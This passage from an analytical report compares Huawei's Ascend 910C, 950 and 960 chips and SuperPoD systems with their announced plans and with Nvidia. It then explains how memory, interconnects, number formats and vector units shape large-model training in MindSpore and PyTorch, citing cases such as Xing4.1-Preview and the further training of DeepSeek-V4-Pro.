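| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth | about 0.8 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s |

The last column comes from Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which lists totals for a cabinet of 64 chips. Dividing by 64 gives exactly the speeds that the white paper lists for a 950 with 32 active cores, whereas the best version has 36. The smaller, air-cooled Atlas 650E has eight 950DTs, and the totals on Huawei's page for it work out to 425 TFLOPS per chip in 16 bits, which matches the version with 28 cores. Both machines use the 96 GB configuration. Neither contains the chip described in the roadmap, with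 the full 1 PFLOPS and 144 GB, so the lower figures are a better basis for buyers' plans.

Huawei's own forecasts also suggest that each 950DT would do about 80 percent of a 910C's training work. Xu said that an Atlas 950 SuperPoD would train models 17 times as fast as the 910C SuperPoD, but it has 21 times as many chips (8,192 against 384). For inference, where FP4 helps, the forecast was 26.5 times the speed, or about 1.24 times per chip. Xu also promised that every new chip would have more memory than its predecessor and twice the memory bandwidth. However, the 950DT has 1.25 times the 910C's bandwidth, the 950PR has half, and the 96 GB version has a quarter less memory.

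The main cause is the smaller die, which Huawei probably chose to improve yield. The 950 has about 60 percent of the 910C's compute silicon, but it adds faster links and the new number formats, which matter a great deal to customers who can work in 8 or 4 bits. The promised doubling begins with the 960. Xu's forecast for its SuperPoD implies about 1.7 times the training speed per chip.

### Deliveries up to December 2026

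The 950PR arrived on time. Huawei began selling the Atlas 350, a plug-in card with the 28-core version of the chip, on 20 March 2026. The card has 112 GB of memory at 1.4 TB/s and draws less than 600 watts. According to Xu, supply was still limited in September.

The 950DT's status is less clear. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD first appeared in public in July, as a 1,024-chip system, according to 钛媒体's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026). David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave the keynote at Connect on 17 September. Huawei's text of it, in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), says 950 SuperPoDs are in commercial use at scale. According to 芯智讯's transcript, Xu told reporters the same day that SuperPoDs built on the 950DT were still in testing, with volume supply due around the turn of the year.

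Both statements could be true if Wang was including machines built on the 950PR, since the 2025 plan also had SuperPoD servers for that chip. Later events fit Xu's version better. Huawei's cloud service was to start on 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first computing cluster built on the 950DT followed in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. It stands in a southern coastal city, serves customers abroad and cost 1 billion yuan, about $150 million. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, that would buy at most 7,500 chips, fewer than in one SuperPoD of the size Xu had promised.

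Huawei met its fourth-quarter date for the 950DT in that a first cluster is running, but customers will get most of their chips in 2027. Huawei also planned a cluster of more than 520,000 950DTs for the fourth quarter of 2026, about twice the size of the 256,000-card cluster it was still deploying in September.

Huawei's text says more than 1,000 SuperPoDs based on the 910C have been deployed, though some reports attribute that figure to the 950. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) also distinguishes between the two. The figure is consistent with the 910C's growth from more than 300 systems in September 2025 to more than 750 in July 2026.

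### The 960 comes early

Slides that Huawei (2026) presented in April still scheduled the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. In September, Wang announced that it would be split into two chips, both due earlier. The 960DT is now planned for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR for the third quarter. Wang said development had gone faster than expected. The 970 is still planned for 2028, but no longer for a specific quarter, and a 980 is planned for 2029. Wang promised that computing power would keep doubling, which would give the 980 about 8 PFLOPS in FP8.

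The 960DT's specifications match or exceed the 2025 plan. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists 288 GB of memory, as planned, and 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, up from the 8 TB/s that the plan implied. The 960PR may be faster in FP4 than planned. The headline of Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) puts its FP4 performance at double expectations, which would be about 8 PFLOPS if the expectation was the roadmap's 4 PFLOPS.

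Wang said the 960DT would be "ready" (就绪) in the first quarter, which need not mean available in quantity. The 950DT shows how far apart readiness and volume supply can be. If the 960DT arrives on time, it will follow the first large deliveries of the 950DT within months, which gives laboratories that can wait a reason to do so. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) noted the earlier deadlines but said that capacity was still short and that some of the numbers still needed a datasheet to support them.

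### The SuperPoDs have shrunk

While the chips moved forward, the machines built from them became smaller.

| SuperPoD | Chips | FP8 | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, plan of 2025 | 8,192 | 8 EFLOPS | 1,152 TB |
| Atlas 950, Huawei's product page | 1,024 | about 0.94 EFLOPS | 98 TB |
| Atlas 960, plan of 2025 | 15,488 | 30 EFLOPS | 4,460 TB |
| 960 SuperPoD, announced in 2026 | 4,096 | 8 EFLOPS | up to 1 PB |

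The 960 chip is as fast as planned in FP8, at 2 PFLOPS, but its SuperPoD has about a quarter of the planned computing power because it has 4,096 chips instead of 15,488. Its total is 8.2 EFLOPS, while the planned system would have reached 31, which Huawei rounded down to 30. Xu had promised the same computing power a year earlier for the 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips at 1 PFLOPS each.

The 950's system shrank even more. Epoch AI describes the full design as three levels: 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group of 1,024, and eight groups joined through another layer of switches. The product page lists only the first two levels, with 64 or 1,024 chips. The white paper still gives 8,192 as the maximum, and Huawei may yet build a system that size. The 1,024-chip system reaches about 500 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 300 for the 384-chip SuperPoD of 910Cs, but uses nearly three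 times as many chips.

A shortage of HBM may have forced the cut. One 960 SuperPoD of the original size would need 4.5 PB of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Chinese-made HBM for 2026 is enough for 240,000 950DTs with 96 GB each, or about 23 PB, so a single SuperPoD would use about a fifth of it.

But a shortage limits how many chips Huawei can sell without determining how many go into each machine. The same 15,488 chips could fill almost four of the smaller systems. A shortage does favour smaller systems indirectly, because more customers can get one and none has to wait for 15,488 chips. Engineering is an equally good explanation, since each added layer of switches brings more cables, delays and failures. Huawei's keynote text gives no reason for the change and does not mention the earlier size. In it, Huawei keeps its earlier goal for clusters, which link many SuperPoDs: up to 512,000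 chips in a standard two-layer network, or a million with additional parallel networks.

### Huawei's case for UnifiedBus and optical links

Huawei argues that the connections between chips can make up for weaker chips. UnifiedBus, the protocol that already links the chips in the 910C SuperPoD, is central to this approach. Huawei opened the version 2.0 specifications to other companies in 2025, and Wang presented 11 computing, networking, storage and management chips built around the protocol.

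Nvidia uses one protocol, NVLink, inside a rack and another, InfiniBand, between racks. Xu said Nvidia's current system provides 1.8 TB/s per GPU inside the rack and 0.2 TB/s outside, while UnifiedBus provides up to 0.8 TB/s between racks. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, said translating between two protocols takes at least a microsecond, while a packet that stays within UnifiedBus can cross from one network level to the next in about 150 nanoseconds.

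Links over these distances have to be optical. Xu said in 2025 that copper can connect two cabinets at most, while ordinary optical links reach far enough but fail too often. UnifiedBus therefore checks for faults at every layer and switches to a spare optical path within about 100 nanoseconds, before the software detects the fault. Xu claimed a range of more than 200 metres and a hundredfold gain in reliability.

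The 960 SuperPoD adds Hi-ONE, a new part that converts electrical signals into light about 5 cm from the chip, an arrangement called near-packaged optics. In an ordinary system, the signals cross the circuit board to a plug-in module that converts them. Each Hi-ONE unit carries 7.2 Tbit/s, so 5,500 of them replace 48,000 modules of 800 Gbit/s. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kW, or about 134 watts per NPU, and doubles the time the system runs between failures.

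The main rival to Huawei's approach is co-packaged optics, which puts the converter about 5 mm from the chip. Xu said Huawei's approach costs nearly 40 percent less and that a failed converter does not mean losing an expensive AI chip. According to the keynote text, Hi-ONE is the first such product in mass production, but Liao said the same day that mass production would begin soon.

Huawei's evidence for the benefit is a simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster, in which SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips had 2.75 times the utilisation of eight-chip servers. Utilisation is the share of peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own computation. Wang also said that communication takes more than 40 percent of training time in conventional clusters. Removing a 40 percent loss entirely would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For a gain of 2.75 times, the conventional cluster would have to lose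 at least 64 percent of its time, so the simulation's baseline must be much worse than the keynote's figure suggests.

Epoch AI objects that the link figures for Nvidia and Huawei measure different things. Each GPU in an Nvidia rack can send data to any other at 0.9 TB/s in each direction, even when all 72 send at once. The 950's 2 TB/s, or 1 TB/s each way, is the rate at which a chip can put data into a shared network. Data for a distant chip then pass through several switches, any of which may be congested. Huawei doesn't publish the total rate at which one half of a SuperPoD can send to the other, which would show how serious the congestion could be. A SuperPoD can still work well if software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

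### Against Nvidia's roadmap

Nvidia's chips are much more powerful than Huawei's, and the gap is growing. In Epoch AI's comparison, Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, nearly seven times as much as the 950. Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027 as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation. The first Ascend to come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024, is the 970, due in late 2028. The gap is smaller relative to price. If a B300 costs $40,000 and a 950DT costs $20,000, the B300 offers 3.4 times the FP4 arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth.

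The doublings Huawei has planned will also require more silicon per chip. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on the 950's manufacturing process and the 970 to gain only about 20 percent in transistor density. A 970 with four times the 950's computing power would then need more than three times the silicon, unless better circuit design makes up part of the difference. Each chip would use more working dies, so Huawei could double the speed of a chip without doubling the total computing power it can sell.

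Huawei answers such comparisons by saying that customers buy whole systems. In 2025 Xu compared the planned Atlas 950 with Nvidia's coming Rubin rack, then called NVL144, and claimed it would have 6.7 times the computing power and 62 times the link bandwidth. Huawei (2025) predicted that its SuperPoDs would remain the most powerful in the world for years. But the Rubin rack has 72 packages (the old name counted dies), so the Atlas 950 would have needed 114 times as many chips to be 6.7 times as fast. By Huawei's numbers, one Rubin GPU is as fast as 17 Ascend 950s in FP8, which is almost the same ratio as Epoch AI's.

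The comparison with Nvidia's Rubin rack also depended on 8,192 chips. Xu's figures imply that the rack reaches about 1.2 EFLOPS in FP8. The 1,024-chip system on Huawei's product page reaches only about 0.94 EFLOPS, although it has more than six times the rack's link bandwidth. The 960 SuperPoD would restore Huawei's lead, with nearly seven times the rack's FP8 speed, if Huawei can build it in quantity in 2027.

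## How does the hardware decide what MindSpore can train?

MindSpore has to divide a large model among many chips. How well this works depends on the chips' memory, links, number formats and vector units.

### How MindSpore splits a model

Large training runs combine several ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups average their gradients (the corrections to the parameters) after every step. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across chips, which must then exchange results in every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few of the layers and passes small batches from group to group, as on an assembly line. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips.

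Some stages of a pipeline have nothing to do at the start and end of each step. With p stages and m small batches, the simplest schedule leaves each stage idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. For four stages and eight batches, that is 3/11, or about 27 percent.

HyperParallel, a library from the MindSpore project, can avoid the pipeline. Each chip permanently stores only a slice of the parameters. Just before a layer runs, the chips collect that layer's full parameters from one another, then discard them afterwards. This saves memory but adds traffic. According to *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the library keeps this traffic inside a SuperPoD because the network between SuperPoDs is about ten times slower. Each SuperPoD holds a complete copy of the model, and only gradients travel between them.

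MindSpore passes the resulting operations to CANN, which supplies a tuned program, or kernel, for each one and a library for transfers between chips. The servers' CPUs submit this work. If one CPU submits work late, its chip reaches the next exchange late and the other chips have to wait. When China Telecom reserved CPU cores for training, throughput rose by 1 to 2 percent on 512 accelerators and by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the technical report on the company's latest models.

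### Memory sets the minimum number of chips

Training takes far more memory than running a finished model. With 16-bit arithmetic and the common Adam optimiser, each parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each correction.

A model with 285 billion parameters therefore needs about 4.6 TB, or 36 chips of 128 GB. A 10-trillion-parameter model needs 160 TB, more than three full 910C SuperPoDs provide at about 49 TB each. The full Atlas 950 that Huawei planned in 2025 would be enough, with 1,152 TB. The 1,024-chip version on Huawei's product page has 98 TB, so the model would need two of them.

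Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the chips save to calculate gradients. Activations grow with the length and number of inputs. Engineers can discard them and recompute them later, which saves memory but takes time. China Telecom's team measured how long each operation took and how much memory its output occupied, then kept the set of outputs that saved the most time within the available memory. One kernel took 38 milliseconds and produced 193 MiB, while another took 13 milliseconds and produced 516 MiB, so keeping the first output saved more time and used less memory. The method shortened a training step from 28.9 to 26.9 seconds.

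The 16 bytes can also be reduced. Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps one running average instead of two, which lowers the total to 12 bytes, so the 285-billion-parameter model needs 27 chips. Developers can also keep the optimiser's data in the servers' ordinary memory. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute did this when it trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro further on 910Cs, as *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes. That model has 1.6 trillion parameters and would otherwise need 25.6 TB, or 200 chips, before activations.

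Finishing training in the time available usually takes many more chips than fitting the model in memory. Sun and colleagues trained a 505-billion-parameter model at 421,000 tokens per second on one 384-chip SuperPoD, although 64 chips could hold it by the 16-byte rule. Huawei's openPangu-2.0-Pro is the same size and was trained on about 34 trillion tokens, which would take one SuperPoD more than two and a half years at that speed. About 8,200 chips could do it in six weeks if the slower links between SuperPoDs didn't slow the training.

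### Links limit how finely a model can be split

Every way of splitting a model across chips requires the chips to exchange data. In the Shenzhen team's first profile of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, communication made up 52 percent of the time the chips spent running kernels. Tensor and data parallelism caused 48 percent of the communication time, pipeline parallelism 37 percent, and expert parallelism only 15 percent. The team attributes the low share for expert parallelism to the SuperPoD's fast links.

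Limited memory causes much of the remaining traffic. Each 910C die has 64 GB, so the team at first had to split the matrices four ways to fit the model, and every split added data exchanges. It later split the experts differently from the rest of the model, which let it split the attention matrices only two ways. It also rejected a pipeline schedule that hides communication better, because the schedule roughly doubles the parameters each device must hold and the dies were already using up to 55 GB.

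The SuperPoD's effect on the pipeline is even clearer. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), whose simulations model the older 910B, used eight-way tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline stages. A basic pipeline would have left the chips idle 19 percent of the time, and interleaving the stages cut this to 10.5 percent. China Telecom removed the pipeline. In a test with 1,024 NPUs, a training step took 36.4 seconds with a basic four-stage pipeline, 34.2 with an interleaved one, and 31.8 without a pipeline.

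### Number formats set speed and stability

The first 910 multiplied matrices in FP16, which cannot represent numbers above 65,504 and rounds very small gradients to zero. Developers had to scale up the loss before calculating gradients and watch for overflow. BF16, available from the 910B onwards, has a wider range and avoids most of these problems.

Engineers still use 32 bits where rounding errors accumulate. Sun and colleagues ran one model's main computation in BF16 but summed its gradients in FP32. Converting between formats takes time. In the Shenzhen profile, one training step contained 40,063 conversions, which took 6 percent of the computing time.

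The lack of FP8 is a bigger disadvantage for the 910C, because it has to use 16 bits for multiplications that newer Nvidia chips can do in 8. Huawei substitutes INT8 in inference, but INT8 works poorly in training because gradients vary too widely in size to be represented well by evenly spaced whole numbers.

### Vector units determine which operations are slow

Matrix multiplication runs well on the 910C. In the Shenzhen profile, the cube units were busy 85 to 95 percent of the time during the main multiplications. Other operations were slow, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro's sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selected part of the earlier text. This saves arithmetic, but the chip has to gather small pieces of data from scattered addresses. Sparse attention took about a quarter of the computing time, more than the two largest groups of matrix multiplications combined.

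The vector units were calculating for only about 15 percent of the time that vector kernels ran, and mostly waited for data, so better data movement would help more than stronger vector units. The team merged small kernels so that intermediate results stayed on the chip, and used an AI agent to rewrite and time the worst ones.

The alternative is to design the model around the chip. China Telecom compared a 60-layer model with a 45-layer one that had wider experts and a similar number of parameters. The 45-layer model had fewer of the small operations between multiplications, and it trained about 10 percent faster. Huawei reached a similar result for Pangu Ultra MoE by simulating about 10,000 designs. In one comparison, 61 layers gave nearly 15 percent more training throughput than 66. Huawei also recommends matrix dimensions that are multiples of 256, so that they still divide into the cube's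 16-by-16 blocks after the model is split.

### What has been trained, and with which framework

Ascend chips also run PyTorch, so a model trained on Ascend is not necessarily a MindSpore model.

| Model | Chip | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Chips | MFU | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, 2021 | 910 | 200 billion (all) | – | 2,048 | – | MindSpore |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | 910B | 718 billion (39 billion) | – | about 6,000 | 30.0% | MindSpeed and Megatron, on PyTorch |
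| TeleChat3, largest version | 910B | over 1 trillion | – | – | – | MindSpore |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, further training, 2026 | 910C | 1.6 trillion | – | at least 1,000 | 34.2% | PyTorch |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro, 2026 | Ascend | 505 billion (18 billion) | about 34 trillion | – | – | – |
| Xing4.1-Preview, 2026 | 910C | 285 billion (17 billion) | – | 8,192 | – | MindSpore |

MFU (model FLOPS utilisation) is the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic that the model uses. A high MFU is hard to reach with mixture-of-experts models because they do less arithmetic for each byte they move. Sun and colleagues reached 48 percent MFU on a dense 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 36 percent for a standard Megatron setup on the same hardware.

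PanGu-α was the early showcase for MindSpore, but Huawei's later flagship models are weaker evidence for the framework. Pangu Ultra MoE used MindSpeed, Huawei's adaptation of Nvidia's Megatron library, and both are built on PyTorch. Huawei published the training code for openPangu-2.0 in September 2026. According to 李 (2026), in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源*, the reinforcement-learning part is built on VERL, another PyTorch tool, and Huawei says its Ascend optimisations raised training efficiency by 30 percent. The model has 505 billion parameters, according to 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026). Huawei executive Yu Chengdong has said it is this size partly because most of the computing power went to other Chinese companies, leaving little for Huawei.

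Outside Huawei, PyTorch is common too. The Shenzhen team ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in it. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), an image and language model trained entirely on Ascend, also used the PyTorch adapter. Its developers found that memory per NPU was the limiting factor.

China Telecom is the main exception. KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips* reports that the company trained its TeleChat3 models on 910Bs with MindSpore, and that the models trailed leading American ones on key benchmarks.

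### Xing4.1-Preview

The strongest recent case for MindSpore is Xing4.1-Preview, which China Telecom released in November 2026 and formally launched on 4 December. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) identifies it as the 285-billion-parameter model in the technical report. The developers capped the model at 300 billion parameters in total and 20 billion active per token to keep it fast enough for long, multi-step tasks. It accepts inputs of up to a million tokens.

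The model was pretrained on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. If each card is a package of two dies, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments, that equals about 21 full SuperPoDs.

The November report's account of the 285-billion-parameter run mentions MindSpore's own execution and data-loading threads, which is good evidence that the team used MindSpore. The name "MindSpore HyperParallel" would not prove this on its own, because the library also runs on PyTorch. Sun and colleagues tested only the PyTorch version, and in September their distributed form of Muon existed only in that version. The evidence for MindSpore is weaker for the reinforcement learning that followed the run, because the team used Slime and SGLang, two tools built around PyTorch.

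Besides removing the pipeline, the engineers reduced duplicated work in the Muon optimiser. Muon needs a whole matrix at once, but each chip stores only a slice, so in a simple implementation every chip in a group assembles the matrix and repeats the same calculation. Assigning each matrix to one chip cut the step from 31.8 to 28.9 seconds. The engineers also had the chips calculate gradients one layer at a time for the part of sparse attention that selects earlier tokens, instead of holding its data until the end. With both changes, the step took 24.5 seconds.

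These are test results, and China Telecom gives neither an MFU nor a token count for the full run. The test results are enough to estimate a rough lower bound on MFU. Each step processed 16 inputs of 262,144 tokens, and the best speed was about 171,000 tokens per second. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so each NPU achieved about 17 TFLOPS. If the 1,024 NPUs were dies, that is under 5 percent of their peak. The true MFU was higher because the estimate leaves out attention, which is a large part of the work at this length. The estimate still suggests that training on very long inputs takes a lot of NPU time, even with all these improvements.

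The finished model is competitive on at least one set of tests. 量子位 reports that in November the model tied for third place in agent tasks on the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, with 96.2 points, 0.4 behind the leaders, and came third in coding with 73.3. Top scores that close together are weak evidence of which model is better. Users do not need MindSpore or Ascend, because China Telecom also supplies the weights in PyTorch form (Faisal, 2026, *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*).

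### How large is the software gap?

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and had returned to Nvidia for training while using Ascend for inference. In June 2026, Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that still none of China's top models were known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips.

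HiSilicon's Liao Heng says the software gap with Nvidia is narrowing, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 on Ascend. A plan is weak evidence, especially from a company whose earlier attempt reportedly failed. The post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is better evidence, though post-training takes much less computation than pretraining. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, a group that included Huawei did this work on at least 1,000 910Cs.

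That project only partly supports Liao's view. The team reached an MFU of 11.7 percent with the openly available training recipe, and 34.2 percent after reorganising the parallelism, the memory and the slowest kernels. The hardware did not change, so the nearly threefold gain came entirely from software. A laboratory with expert engineers can now train very large models on the 910C, but one that starts from the standard recipe may need about three times as many chips for the same work.

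### What the Ascend 950DT should change

FP8 alone will not make the 950DT much faster at training. In the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the chip's FP8 speed is about 20 percent above the 910C's 16-bit speed. Matrix multiplication took a third of the computing time in the Shenzhen profile, so doing all of it 20 percent faster would cut the total computing time by only about 6 percent. FP8 also barely reduces the total memory needed, because the optimiser's data usually stay in higher precision. With 96 GB per chip, the 285-billion-parameter model would need at least 48 chips instead of 36.

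The faster links should matter more. They have about twice the 910C's bandwidth, and parameters sent in FP8 take up half the space. If communication takes 52 percent of kernel time and all of it depends on bandwidth, doubling the bandwidth would save about a quarter of kernel time. The real saving would be smaller, since some of the communication time is spent waiting for other chips and some already overlaps with computation. The 950's smaller memory fetches and ability to run many small threads should also help with sparse attention, where the 910C loses much of its time fetching scattered data.

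Huawei's claim that SuperPoDs raise utilisation 2.75 times in a 100,000-chip cluster comes from a simulation. The measured gains described here come from clusters of at most 8,192 accelerators.
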